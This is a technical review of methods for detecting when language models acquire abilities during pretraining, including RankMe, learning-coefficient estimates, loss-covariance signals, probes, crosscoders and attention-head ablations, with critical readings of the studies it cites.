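Billa gives no rates for the model with 85 million parameters. Each model has four hard tasks, so 75% means three of four, and the hard-task result amounts to 14 successes in 16 cases. The two figures for the 25.2-million-parameter model contradict each other, since three successes in eight tasks would already be 37.5%.

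The low rates for all tasks come from what happens at the start of training. In the first 200 steps, RankMe collapses for every task in every model, then recovers at a different speed for each task. The larger models learn copying, reversing, comparing and parity during or just after this collapse. For these tasks, an early change in RankMe indicates little more than the start of training.

For hard tasks, there is a lead in most cases, but it is short. RankMe led by a median of about 700 steps in the smallest model, which learned the hard tasks at the middle difficulty level between steps 6,000 and 19,000. Billa's checkpoints are 500 steps apart after step 10,000, so a 700-step lead covers one or two of them.

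#### What the collapse means

Billa also finds that the lowest value of RankMe depends on the task. Averaged over the five models, it is 2.1 for modular arithmetic, 3.9 for addition, 5.3 for multiplication and 6.2 for sorting. The value for modular arithmetic hardly varies with model size. Billa's explanation is that remainders can be arranged on a circle, as on a clock face, and a circle needs two dimensions.

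This is hard to accept because the models reach the low point within 200 steps but don't pass the two harder levels of modular arithmetic until sometime between step 2,500 and step 16,000. At step 200, they don't yet have a working clock face. A low RankMe at that point could simply mean that a model treats nearly all inputs of a task alike, but nobody has tested this.

Billa's measurements show that the last layer collapsed furthest, but not that it collapsed first, so they don't establish the paper's claim that the collapse spreads from the output layers downward. At the low point, deeper layers had lower values in all 32 combinations of task and model that Billa checked. In the 25.2-million-parameter model, for example, RankMe for modular arithmetic was 14.8 in the first layer and 2.3 in the last.

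### Do the two studies of the learning coefficient conflict?

Billa found that the learning coefficient changed at the same time as performance in 23 of 24 cases and after it in the other. This timing mostly agrees with Hoogland and colleagues, who claim that their stages "coincide" with changes in the model, though in places only roughly. Billa instead presents the results as a contrast, saying Hoogland and colleagues found that the coefficient changes first, which their paper doesn't claim.

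Billa suggests that training on many tasks at once explains the difference. This fits the straight-line experiment, which has a single task, but not the language model, which learned from varied text. A better explanation is that the two papers define events differently. Hoogland and colleagues mark the plateaus between changes, while Billa's test compares the timing of the changes themselves. In the language model, induction heads form during stage 4, which lasts 8,500 steps. That stage could start before induction begins even if the coefficient and the model's performance rose together, and Billa's test would then find no lead.

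The estimator's settings could also affect the results. The pull $\gamma$ was 100 for the two-layer language model (a table in the paper gives 200) and 10,000 in Billa's experiment. Billa set $\beta$ to 1, above the recommended limit for any realistic number of examples, and doesn't report $n$. If $n$ was 200, a direction with a curvature of 1 would contribute about 0.01 to the estimate. With Hoogland and colleagues' settings, it would contribute about 0.09, but the correct value is 0.5. Billa's estimates may therefore be closer to average curvature than to the coefficient. Repeating the estimate changed it by less than 5%, but that shows only that the procedure is consistent. Rerunning the estimator on the saved checkpoints with a weaker pull would show whether the setting distorted the results. The original estimates took only about five GPU-hours, so this wouldn't take long.

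There is no good evidence yet that the coefficient gives early warning, although it can mark a change that nobody was looking for. Hoogland and colleagues point to later work by Wang and colleagues (2025), who measure the coefficient for separate parts of a network and on chosen kinds of data. This makes the measurement less global and probably more useful for studying a particular ability.

Billa also tested whether the Fisher effective rank could replace the coefficient, since in theory the coefficient is half the Fisher rank in well-behaved cases. This held for three of four tasks late in training, but the two were only weakly correlated over the whole run ($\rho = 0.32$). The Fisher rank was also slower to compute, taking 85 seconds compared with 11 for the coefficient.

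The spectrum of the weight updates also gives no clear early warning. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) tracks the ratio of the second to the third singular value in a 51-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories. The ratio rises, levels off and collapses, and the shift coincides with a plateau in the loss.

### Predicting which task comes next

If RankMe often moves before an onset, its early values might also show which task a model will learn first. Billa tested this using the lowest RankMe value for each task during the collapse. Across all tasks, these values correlate with the order of the onsets ($\rho$ between 0.57 and 0.90, depending on the model), but most of that correlation comes from the difference between easy and hard tasks, which one could predict from the task descriptions.

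A stricter test is to count how often RankMe orders pairs of tasks correctly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time if there are no ties.

| Pairs compared | Right order |
|---|---|
| One easy task and one hard task | 88% |
| Two hard tasks | 78% |
| Two easy tasks | 27% |
| Tasks whose order changes with model size | 26% |

The 27% may be no worse than guessing, because there is little order to predict among the easy tasks. At the middle difficulty level, the largest model passes all four tasks at step 200, and 13 of the 30 pairs across the five models are tied. If Billa counted ties as failures, guessing would score about 28%.

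The last row matters most in practice. Addition comes before modular arithmetic in the smallest model but after it in the others. A developer who has watched a small model learn would want to know about such reversals before training a bigger one, and RankMe usually gets them wrong.

### From separate tasks to ordinary text

In these experiments, Billa measured RankMe on examples like those in the training data. A language model trained on web text has no separate tasks to draw examples from. To apply the same method to Pythia, Billa therefore wrote or collected seven sets of 16 to 200 prompts, covering arithmetic, factual recall, grammar and other abilities.

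The early collapse reappeared in the models with 160 and 410 million parameters, where RankMe fell by 50% to 75% and reached its lowest point around steps 32 to 256. The seven sets also ranked in the same order in both models, but this may partly reflect how varied the prompts are, since both models received the same ones.

RankMe's early warning for individual abilities did not carry over to the 160-million- and 410-million-parameter models. In the smaller model, RankMe changed after performance did. In the larger one, the results varied by ability, and for some even the direction of the correlation differed. Billa attributes the failure to the mismatch between hand-made prompts and training data, and adds that the small prompt sets make the measurements noisy. Anyone who monitors real pretraining faces the same mismatch.

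### Losses that fluctuate together

*From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (Hennick and Corlouer, 2026) describes a signal that needs only the model's loss on a fixed set of examples. A researcher records the loss on each example at regular intervals and computes the covariance matrix of these losses over a sliding window. If a new ability affects many examples, their losses should begin to move together.

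Suppose there are four examples, each with a loss variance of 1. If the losses fluctuate independently, their covariance matrix has eigenvalues 1, 1, 1 and 1. If they move identically, the eigenvalues are 4, 0, 0 and 0. The alarm signal is the variance of the eigenvalues, called the spectral heat capacity, which rises from 0 in the first case to 3 in the second. The participation ratio, which measures the number of independent patterns of movement, falls from 4 to 1.

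The theory comes from physics. A system near the bottom of a valley returns there after a disturbance, and it returns more slowly if the valley is flatter. In some transitions, the valley flattens gradually beforehand, so the fluctuations grow and give a warning. Hennick and Corlouer prove that their signal gives early warning of transitions of this type. In other transitions, the system jumps to another valley that has become more favourable, and neither valley has to flatten first. The blog post *early warning signals for capabilities during training*, which explains the preprint, acknowledges that such jumps generally give no warning and argues that neural networks can have both kinds of transition, but nobody knows beforehand which kind a new ability will bring.

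The researchers tested the method on linear networks, induction heads, grokking (where a network generalises long after it has memorised its training data) and emergent misalignment (where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely). According to the post, it worked in essentially all of them without tuning. But these were all known transitions, so the tests don't show how often the method gives false alarms.

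False alarms seem likely. A reader of the post asked whether a gradually learned skill would also produce one dominant eigenvalue, and it probably would. If all four losses decline steadily by the same amount across the window, they are perfectly correlated and the participation ratio is 1, even though nothing sudden has happened. A higher learning rate could also raise the heat capacity, because doubling all the fluctuations multiplies it by 16. A usable alarm would at least have to remove the common trend and correct for scale.

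The method has one advantage over RankMe and the learning coefficient. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue shows which examples are moving together, so a researcher can read those examples and guess what they have in common. This works only if the set includes examples that need the new ability, and ensuring that it does is an unsolved problem for larger models, according to the post.

### A jump in Pythia-1.4B

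In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) reduce the activations for a document at each layer to two numbers. One measures how far the document's average activation lies from that of other documents, relative to the variation within the document. The other is the number of directions in which its tokens' activations vary. As a document passes through the layers, the two numbers trace a path. In eight trained models from five families, the paths all ended in the same small region. In most of 156 networks with random weights, the paths moved away from that region, toward either near-identical activations or noise.

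Song and colleagues then followed one training run, Pythia-1.4B, at 19 checkpoints. Between steps 256 and 512, the share of measurements from the later layers that fell in the region jumped from almost zero to the vast majority. Position alone could not distinguish a trained model from an untrained one, because the untrained model's measurements also happened to fall there, so the researchers also measured how far each layer's movement continued the previous layer's. This carry-over was about 0.29 in the random networks and zero in the trained ones, and in Pythia it dropped to nearly zero in the same interval.

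Song and colleagues compare the jump to the formation of induction heads but tested no ability. Other measurements suggest that the jump came before the induction heads formed. Howe analyzed five Pythia models and found no induction at step 512 but found it at step 1,000. Also at step 256, RankMe was recovering from its collapse in Billa's smaller Pythia models, and the future induction head that Xu tracked in Pythia 1B already had a high effective rank. That head's early rise may have been part of a change in the whole network, which would make it even weaker evidence of a warning specific to induction.

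An alarm triggered by this reorganisation would have come shortly before induction, but also before everything else the model learned later, so it would not have identified induction specifically. The Hessian seems to have a similar limitation. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which the Hessian's largest eigenvalue grows early in training and then fluctuates around a threshold, which marks one broad transition rather than a separate one for each ability.

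Billa looked for a later and more specific change in Pythia-2.8B, whose arithmetic is known to improve abruptly around step 65,000. Across 17 checkpoints from steps 50,000 to 80,000, RankMe declined steadily on all seven sets of prompts, with nothing unusual in the arithmetic set at the transition. Tests for specific abilities are therefore still worth running when a global measure changes smoothly, though a jump in the measure is a good reason to run them and save more checkpoints.

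## Probes and feature dictionaries trained on checkpoints

Measures of the whole network can show that something has changed without showing what. Researchers looking for a known property can instead train a small model, called a probe, to predict it from a checkpoint's activations. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain information about the property.

### Fitting a linear probe

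A linear probe needs examples with two labels, such as "She betrayed the woman" (moral content) and "She greeted the woman" (neutral). The researcher runs each sentence through a checkpoint and averages one layer's activations over the tokens, which gives a vector $h$. The probe then computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $p$ is the estimated probability that the sentence has moral content. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, and the language model stays frozen. With two equally common labels, guessing is right 50% of the time. An accuracy of 95% on new sentences means that a flat boundary in the space of activations puts 95% of them on the correct side.

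High accuracy can reflect what the probe learned rather than what the model learned. An activation vector in a billion-parameter model typically has about 2,000 numbers, and a linear probe with that many weights can usually fit any labelling of a few hundred training sentences, even a random one. Testing on new sentences exposes a probe that has memorised whole sentences, but a probe can still score well by memorising a single word, such as "betrayed", that occurs in both the training and the test sentences.

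A control task measures how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorising words. The researcher gives each word a random label, keeps that label wherever the word occurs, and trains an identical probe to predict it. The model can't have learned these labels during pretraining, so any success comes from the probe recognising words and memorising their labels. If a probe scores 95% on the real labels, that is poor evidence that the model represents the property when the score on the random labels is 90%, but much better evidence when it is 55%. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, a single-author preprint by Orion Reblitz-Richardson, cites Hewitt and Liang (2019) for the idea of control tasks.

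A probe that passes this check may still detect information that the model doesn't use. Suppose an early layer writes information along a direction of the residual stream that no later layer reads. A probe could decode it perfectly, but removing it would leave the model's output unchanged. In the finished OLMo 3 7B, Reblitz-Richardson found that probe accuracy peaked in layer 10, while interventions on the activations had the largest effect in layer 0. This comparison is weak, as the paper acknowledges, because many layers had nearly perfect accuracy and no control tested whether the interventions affected moral content in particular.

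### Accuracy levels off early

In the preprint's main experiment, Reblitz-Richardson trained linear probes on all 16 layers of OLMo 2 1B at its 37 early-training checkpoints, which end at step 36,000. The data were 240 pairs of moral and neutral sentences. Averaged over the layers, accuracy was 59% before training, 73% at step 1,000, 94% at step 4,000 and 95% at step 36,000. This average alone would have shown almost no change over the last 32,000 steps.

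The untrained network probably scores above 50% because even random weights give different words different activations. A non-neural classifier that sees only which words a sentence contains gets 86% on this dataset. The paper dates the onset to step 1,000, where average accuracy first passes 70%, but even the best layer scored only about 80% there, which is worse than the word-only classifier. Across the four probes in the study, onset comes earlier when the labels are easier to guess from words.

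To test whether the model represents more than words, Reblitz-Richardson wrote 200 harder pairs in which context decides the moral meaning. In one pair, a woman lies to her parents either to protect her brother or to humiliate him. The pairs use four kinds of construction, which share almost none of the words that decide the label. Probes trained on three kinds and tested on the fourth scored 85% on the finished model, compared with 60% for the word classifier. During early training, this transfer score rose from 55% at step 0 to about 82% by step 9,000 and then stayed there. This is good evidence that the activations come to contain information about context, though it doesn't show that the model acts on it.

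The harder probe also shows how uncertain a probe's onset date can be. Reblitz-Richardson trained it four times on the same checkpoints, with different data splits and starting weights. Its accuracy on new pairs passed 70% at step 4,000 in two runs and at step 7,000 in the other two. The transfer score passed 70% at step 3,000. These differences come entirely from the measurement, since the model was the same each time.

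### Adding noise until the probe fails

Since accuracy can't rise much above 95%, Reblitz-Richardson proposes to measure how much disturbance a trained probe tolerates. The method adds random noise to the test activations of layer $\ell$ and finds the smallest noise level at which accuracy drops below 60%:

$$\sigma_\ell^* = \min\{\sigma : \text{accuracy on } h_\ell + \varepsilon < 0.6\}, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

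This level is the critical noise. A layer with a low critical noise is fragile. The main experiment uses seven noise levels, from 0.1 to 100, each about three times the one before.

Suppose every test example lies on the correct side of the probe's boundary, at distance $d$ from it. If we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the probe is right with probability $\Phi(d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This equals 0.6 when $\sigma \approx 4d$, so critical noise is about four times the distance to the boundary. Critical noise can keep rising after accuracy has reached its maximum if training pushes the two classes further apart. However, it also doubles if every activation doubles, even though the classes are then no easier to tell apart.

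Differences in activation scale can make critical noise appear to detect a change that accuracy misses. In the raw results, average critical noise rose to 18.3 at step 4,000 and fell to 4.7 by step 36,000, while accuracy stayed flat. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer's activations to the same typical size and retrained the probes, the decline disappeared, and critical noise went from 13.8 to 15.0 over the same steps. Most of the difference between layers also disappeared. Before rescaling, typical activations are about eight times larger in late layers than in early ones, so a fixed amount of noise disturbs the early layers far more.

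Rescaling removes the decline in the average, which covers the same 16 layers at every checkpoint, so the activations' scale must have changed during training. Raw values can therefore mislead when comparing checkpoints at a fixed layer, though the paper treats them as safe for this and describes scale as a problem only for comparisons between layers. Anyone who measures fragility during pretraining should rescale at every checkpoint.

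The remaining evidence for fragility comes from an experiment in which Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned three copies of the step-1,000 checkpoint, one on moral stories, one on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong" and one on text without moral content. Probe accuracy ended at 74% to 75% in all three. After correction for scale, critical noise was 1.37 for the repeated statements, 1.75 for the stories and 1.87 for the other text. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the statements and the stories runs from 0.01 to 0.91, barely excluding zero. Fragility may therefore distinguish models with similar probe accuracy, but there is no good evidence yet that it reveals further development during pretraining.

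### Predicting benchmark scores without generating answers

A probe can also predict whether the model will solve a problem. Many benchmarks require the model to generate a long answer, which takes much more time than processing the question. To avoid generating answers, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, run a checkpoint on the question alone and pass its activations to a probe, which estimates the probability of a correct answer.

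To train the probe, they first generate eight answers to each training question and use the share of correct answers as the label. The training sets for OLMo 3 7B contain about 29,500 questions from six benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and programming. The best probe is a small transformer whose layers read the layers of the large one. If $H^{(k)}$ holds the large model's activations at layer $k$, the probe's activations are

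$$Z^{(k)} = \mathrm{Decoder}^{(k)}\big(Z^{(k-1)} + H^{(k)}W^{(k)}\big)$$

where $W^{(k)}$ is a trained matrix that shrinks the activations to the probe's size. The final layer's output at the last token of the question becomes the predicted probability. Training minimises the squared difference between this prediction and the label.

Liu and colleagues compare the small transformer with three alternatives at step 800,000. One, the LoRA probe, adds small trainable matrices to the large model's weights. A question counts as solved if at least half of the answers to it were right. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen solved question gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen unsolved one, so guessing gives 0.5.

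| Predictor | AUROC | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| The model's loss on the question | 0.58 | 0.150 |
| Linear probe | 0.58 | 0.142 |
| LoRA probe | 0.68 | 0.134 |
| Small transformer | 0.79 | 0.105 |

A mean squared error of 0.105 corresponds to a typical error of about 32 percentage points on a single question, so the probe isn't reliable for individual questions. Some of the error is noise in the labels, because each label comes from only eight answers. Errors on separate questions partly cancel in a benchmark's average score, where the probe was off by 2.6 points on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and by 1.6 points on MMLU, a large test of general knowledge.

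#### How much time it saves

The probe takes three minutes per checkpoint, about 16 times faster than the 47 minutes needed to generate answers. But it first requires 5.9 hours of label collection and 2.5 hours of training, so it saves time only from the 12th checkpoint on. For 50 checkpoints, it cuts the total from 39 hours to about 11.

A simpler way to save time is to generate answers to a random subset of the questions. Liu and colleagues report that the probe is more accurate than a 2% subset, which was off by 23 points on HumanEval and 3.2 on MMLU. But a 2% subset is too small for a fair comparison. It contains only about one of HumanEval's 64 test problems, and by the paper's timings, 11 hours would be enough to generate answers to 28% of the questions at all 50 checkpoints. For MMLU, that would be about 3,900 questions, with a sampling error below one percentage point. A subset of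 that size would probably be more accurate than the probe on MMLU, although the probe should still be more accurate on a benchmark as small as HumanEval.

#### Later checkpoints and new abilities

The probe seems to keep working as the model changes. One trained at step 200,000 had an AUROC of 0.76 at that checkpoint and 0.75 at the last. Liu and colleagues also tested OLMo 3 32B, where a probe trained at step 100,000 had an AUROC of 0.75 at step 656,000. The LoRA probe deteriorated much faster, from 0.67 to 0.57 over the 7B model's training run.

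AUROC measures only whether a probe ranks the questions correctly, and easy questions tend to remain easier than hard ones during training. Suppose a probe always predicts success rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for three questions. At one checkpoint, the true success rates are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, and at a later one they are 0.4, 0.7 and 1. The probe ranks the questions correctly both times, although its predictions never changed and the average success rate tripled.

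Squared error is a better test of whether a probe tracks improvement. In Apertus-8B, another open model, the error of a probe trained at the 400,000 mark rose from 0.080 to 0.138 by the end of the run. A new probe trained on the final checkpoint had an error of 0.109, so about half of the increase arose because the old probe was outdated.

None of these experiments tests an unseen task. Liu and colleagues hold out questions, but the training and test questions come from the same benchmarks. They also don't test whether a probe detects the onset of a capability. Their earliest probe for the 7B model comes from step 200,000 of about 1.4 million, when the model could already solve some questions from every benchmark.

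Such a probe is unlikely to reliably detect an ability that was absent from its training data. If the model fails every question of some kind when the researchers collect labels, the labels for those questions are all zero. The probe can then minimise its error by predicting zero whenever it recognises that kind of question, and its training data doesn't show what the activations would look like if the model could answer. It might still succeed if correct answers produce a similar pattern in the activations across tasks, but this would need to be tested. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers could train the probe directly on the questions they want to monitor. That would increase the risk of missing a new ability, because the probe could memorise each question's success rate at one checkpoint. For an ability that the model doesn't have yet, generating answers to a few dozen questions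 at each checkpoint is a safer test.

### One dictionary for several checkpoints

Both kinds of probe can find only what their labels describe, whereas a feature dictionary needs no labels. It approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long list. Researchers then read the passages where a feature is most active and try to work out what it detects. If they train a separate dictionary for every checkpoint, however, feature 100 in one dictionary doesn't correspond to feature 100 in the next.

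A crosscoder solves this by learning one list for several checkpoints at once. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, apply the method to pretraining. They run the same text through each checkpoint $c$, record the activations $x_c$ and compute a single set of feature strengths $f$ from all of them:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^c_{\text{enc}}\,x_c + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_c = W^c_{\text{dec}}\,f + b^c_{\text{dec}}$$

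ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each checkpoint has its own matrix $W^c_{\text{dec}}$ for turning the features back into activations, so a feature can be strong in one checkpoint and absent from another. Training minimises

$$\sum_c \lVert x_c - \hat{x}_c \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_c \sum_i f_i\,\lVert W^c_{\text{dec},i} \rVert$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions, and the second penalises using many features, with a weight of $\lambda$.

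Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layer of three models with about a billion parameters each. They chose checkpoints where accuracy on a grammar test or the activations changed markedly.

| Model | Checkpoints (billions of tokens) |
|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.128, 1, 4 and 286 |
| OLMo 1B | 2, 4, 33 and 3,048 |
| BLOOM 1B | 0.55, 6, 55 and 341 |

Each crosscoder covers two or three of these checkpoints and trains on 400 million tokens.

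### When a feature begins to matter

The grammar test is subject–verb agreement. After "The octopi", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". A feature's indirect effect is how much setting that feature to zero lowers the model's preference for the correct verb, measured in log-probability. Bayazit and colleagues estimate these effects with integrated gradients, a method related to attribution patching that averages the gradient over several steps between the feature's normal value and zero.

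The Relative Indirect Effect compares these estimates across checkpoints. For feature $i$ and checkpoint $c$, it is

$$\mathrm{RelIE}_{i,c} = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_{i,c}|}{\sum_{c'} |\mathrm{IE}_{i,c'}|}$$

The values for one feature add up to 1. A feature with effects of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 at three checkpoints has most of its importance at the last. Because the formula uses absolute values, a feature that hurts performance at one checkpoint and helps equally at the next scores 0.5 at both and looks stable. Anyone using the measure should also check the original effects and their signs.

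These are some of the features that Bayazit and colleagues found in Pythia:

| What the feature seems to detect | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

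Early features tend to respond to particular words or fragments, and later ones to grammatical categories. The model's accuracy rose from about 50% at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion and then barely changed, but the features behind it kept changing. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, several early features were used for only one language, while later ones were used for several. By the end, the European languages shared many of their ten most important features for number agreement. Hindi shared fewer, and most of those responded to punctuation.

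With so few checkpoints, the method can only roughly date when a feature begins to matter. The preposition feature began to matter somewhere between 4 and 286 billion tokens, which is almost the whole run. The method also can't track a run in progress in this form, because Bayazit and colleagues chose the checkpoints after training and always included the final one.

As a check, they ablated the ten most important features one at a time and compared the measured effects with the estimates. For one type of sentence in Pythia, Relative Indirect Effect had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the measured change in a feature's importance from 128 million to 1 billion tokens. An older measure, which compares only the lengths of a feature's output vectors, reached 0.32, but it did slightly better than Relative Indirect Effect in some OLMo comparisons.

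This check shows that the estimates approximate feature ablations well, but the dictionary may still leave out part of what the model does. Replacing Pythia's activations with the three-checkpoint crosscoder's reconstructions raised the loss by 0.03 nats at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. The increase at 286 billion tokens is large, so the list of late features is probably the least complete. The feature labels are the researchers' own interpretations, and many early features had no clear meaning.

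### The cost of training a crosscoder

Bayazit and colleagues estimate that training takes about 6 hours on one A100 for two checkpoints and 12 hours for three. We can roughly compare this with the earlier ablation example, a model with a billion parameters and 128 heads, by assuming that an A100 sustains 125 trillion operations per second, about 40% of its peak.

| Method | Checkpoints | Time | Hardware |
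|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes with fragility tests | 37 | 80 minutes | Laptop |
| Fingerprint pass for one ability | 154 | About 20 minutes | One A100 |
| Crosscoder, one layer | 3 | 12 hours | One A100 |
| Single-head ablation sweep for one ability | 154 | About 45 hours | One A100 |

A crosscoder therefore falls between fingerprints and a full sweep in total computing time, but it covers far fewer checkpoints. Sweeping only three checkpoints would take less than an hour, but researchers can reuse a crosscoder for other abilities and recompute only the indirect effects. Ignoring that recomputation, the crosscoder takes less time than the sweeps once a researcher studies about 14 abilities at the same three checkpoints. For one ability, the better reason to train a crosscoder is to learn what kind of information the model uses, which researchers can't learn from a list of important heads.

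## When a cheap ranking picks the wrong components

Ablating every head for every ability takes a lot of compute, so researchers often rank the heads by a signal that takes less compute and ablate only those at the top. This proxy ranking is useful only if the ability depends on the top-ranked heads. Researchers can also rank whole abilities by proxy. Billa did this with RankMe, which was usually wrong about tasks whose order changes with model size. Failures of head rankings are better documented, mainly because Xu published enough ablations to check the rankings.

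### General signals and specific abilities

The integral of effective rank is higher for heads whose output stays varied through training, whatever those heads do. Xu reports that in the three models with about a billion parameters, attention sinks and generic heads in the first two layers rank above the induction heads.

Finding sinks there is surprising, because a head that always copies the same thing should have an effective rank near 1. The reason may be that effective rank ignores the size of the output. Dividing all of a head's singular values by 100 leaves their shares unchanged, so a sink with a tiny output can still score highly if that output varies. Recording the average length of each head's output would show whether this happens.

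Pythia 410M shows how much the integral can miss. Xu removed several groups of heads and measured accuracy on the induction test.

| Heads removed | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.7% |
| Highest by integral | 6 | 2.1% |
| Induction selectivity of at least 100 | 8 | 0.10% |
| Induction selectivity of at least 50 | 11 | 0% |

Only three of the 11 induction heads are among the 30 heads with the highest integrals, and the most selective induction head is not one of the three. A random list of 30 from the model's 384 heads would contain about one induction head on average, so the integral does better than chance but misses most of the circuit.

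If the attention pattern that a task needs is known, the remedy is to screen every head for it. There is little reason to narrow down the heads first using the integral of effective rank, as Xu also suggests. In Pythia 410M, keeping only the top 30 would have discarded eight of the 11 relevant heads. Ranking first would also save almost no computation, because the screen and the integral use the same pass over the test data.

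### Heads that the list leaves out

A ranking can also miss important heads in a small model trained on a single artificial task. In run s42 of the secret-code experiment, effective rank picked out four first-layer heads that accounted for most of the model's accuracy. In run s271, which used a different seed, it picked out four heads in the last two layers. Xu removed those four at step 2,000 and, in a separate test, removed the first-layer heads with the same numbers as those picked out in s42.

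| Heads removed from s271 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 52.6% |
| The four that effective rank picked | 27.3% |
| Four first-layer heads that it passed over | 25.1% |
| Random heads in the last two layers | 51.8% |

The heads that the ranking passed over mattered as much as the ones it picked. The signal in s271 was also much weaker than in s42. The effective rank of the chosen heads changed by only 9 to 11 during training, compared with 20 to 23 in s42. Some first-layer heads in s271 may have changed by nearly as much as the chosen ones, since Xu says only that none exceeded 11. Xu still describes the gap between chosen and other heads as wide, and writes in a figure caption that removing another run's heads has no effect, which the table contradicts.

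Xu concludes that both runs use the same four first-layer heads. The heads in a layer start out interchangeable, so head numbers shouldn't correspond across seeds unless the runs share their starting weights. Without shared weights, a match would be a strange coincidence, since there are 1,820 ways to choose four heads from 16. It seems more likely that s271 depends on many first-layer heads and that removing almost any four of them would hurt performance. Xu's random control can't distinguish these explanations because it covers only the last two layers, but removing random sets of first-layer heads would.

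Short lists based on attention patterns have the same weakness. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) takes the five heads in each model that attend most strongly to the induction target and replaces their outputs with averages. This destroys between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit that the models get from repeated text. More than a third of the benefit survives in every model, either because other heads were already contributing or because they compensate for the missing ones. In both cases, a researcher who wants the whole circuit has to keep extending the list until removing more heads makes no difference.

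### The right attention pattern without the function

A head can attend to the right token and then lower that token's probability. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, found many such heads in a model trained with a method called HAPAX. HAPAX ignores the loss on any token that completes a pair of tokens already seen in the text, so the model gains nothing by learning to predict that token through induction. This excludes 31.7% of the training tokens from the loss.

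HAPAX training ignores selected tokens. After 5,000 steps, a billion-parameter model trained this way correctly continued a repeated random sequence 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model trained with the same settings. Ignoring the same number of tokens at random left accuracy at 93.5%, so the choice of tokens explains the difference.

Şahin and colleagues then took the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in each model and ablated them one at a time. They replaced each head's output only at the final position, because the information that previous-token heads supply to induction is stored at earlier positions. Six of the ten heads suppressed the right token in the HAPAX model, compared with two in the ordinary model.

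Part of the difference comes from using a fixed-length list. Twelve of the ordinary model's 128 heads had a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point in training, but only one head in the HAPAX model did, so most of the HAPAX top ten have weak patterns. A minimum score would have excluded many of them, but it might have kept the ordinary model's two suppressing heads, which matter more for normal pretraining.

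*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) also traces induction heads back to the training examples that help them form, and this works less well with a score based on attention alone than with one that also covers what the head writes. Şahin and colleagues checked directly which tokens each head promotes by multiplying its output by the model's final matrices, which takes little compute. In a sequence A B … A, a head that attends to B but doesn't promote it shouldn't count as an induction head without further evidence.

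#### A proxy for in-context learning

HAPAX also shows a problem with Olsson and colleagues' measure of in-context learning, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. This measure improved suddenly in the ordinary model but got worse during training in the HAPAX model, even though the HAPAX model still learned tasks whose answers it couldn't copy, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing examples for Greece and China.

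Across 34 such tasks, the HAPAX model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. When Şahin and colleagues removed examples that happened to contain the right answer, the HAPAX model scored higher, at 22.1% to 15.1%. The loss difference therefore mostly tracks copying. On tokens that induction can't predict, the loss difference showed no jump in the ordinary model and didn't distinguish the two models. These results come mainly from one seed, although two more runs and a larger model showed similar trends.

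#### Names in a sentence

In indirect object identification (IOI), the task with Mary and John, the relevant attention pattern depends heavily on the model. Xu screened for four patterns and removed the heads that matched each one. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
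| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Heads attending to the right name | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Heads attending to the wrong name | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Pythia did better without the heads selected for their attention to the right name. The improvement may be noise, since removing random heads from the same layers raised accuracy by an average of 2.7 points, with a standard deviation of 4.0.

The heads probably do contribute, though. Removing them together with the heads that attend to the wrong name lowered Pythia's accuracy by 53 points, far more than removing each group separately would suggest. They may provide a backup that matters only when the other group is missing. In OLMoE, removing the heads that attend to the wrong name barely changed accuracy, but it reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one from 3.95 to 0.95 logits (the scores that softmax turns into probabilities). It is therefore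 worth testing groups both separately and together, and recording this lead as well as accuracy.

### Rankings that go out of date

An early ranking can be correct and still mislead later, because the heads that perform induction change. To measure this, Xu compared the heads that pass the induction screen when the first head passes with those that pass it at the end:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{heads in both circuits}}{\text{heads in either circuit}}$$

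The overlap between the early and final circuits is 0.33 in Pythia 1B, 0.33 in OLMo 1B and 0.29 in OLMoE. In Pythia, the figures are consistent with an early circuit of five heads and a final circuit of three that share two heads ($2/6 = 0.33$). The early screen then finds two of the three final heads, but three of the five heads it selects are not in the final circuit.

The OLMo overlap of one third is less certain. Xu reports that no heads dropped out in OLMo, so that figure means only one of the three final heads passed at first. But Xu says the circuit formed at about 10 billion tokens, and elsewhere reports that two of the final heads had passed by then. That would make the overlap two thirds.

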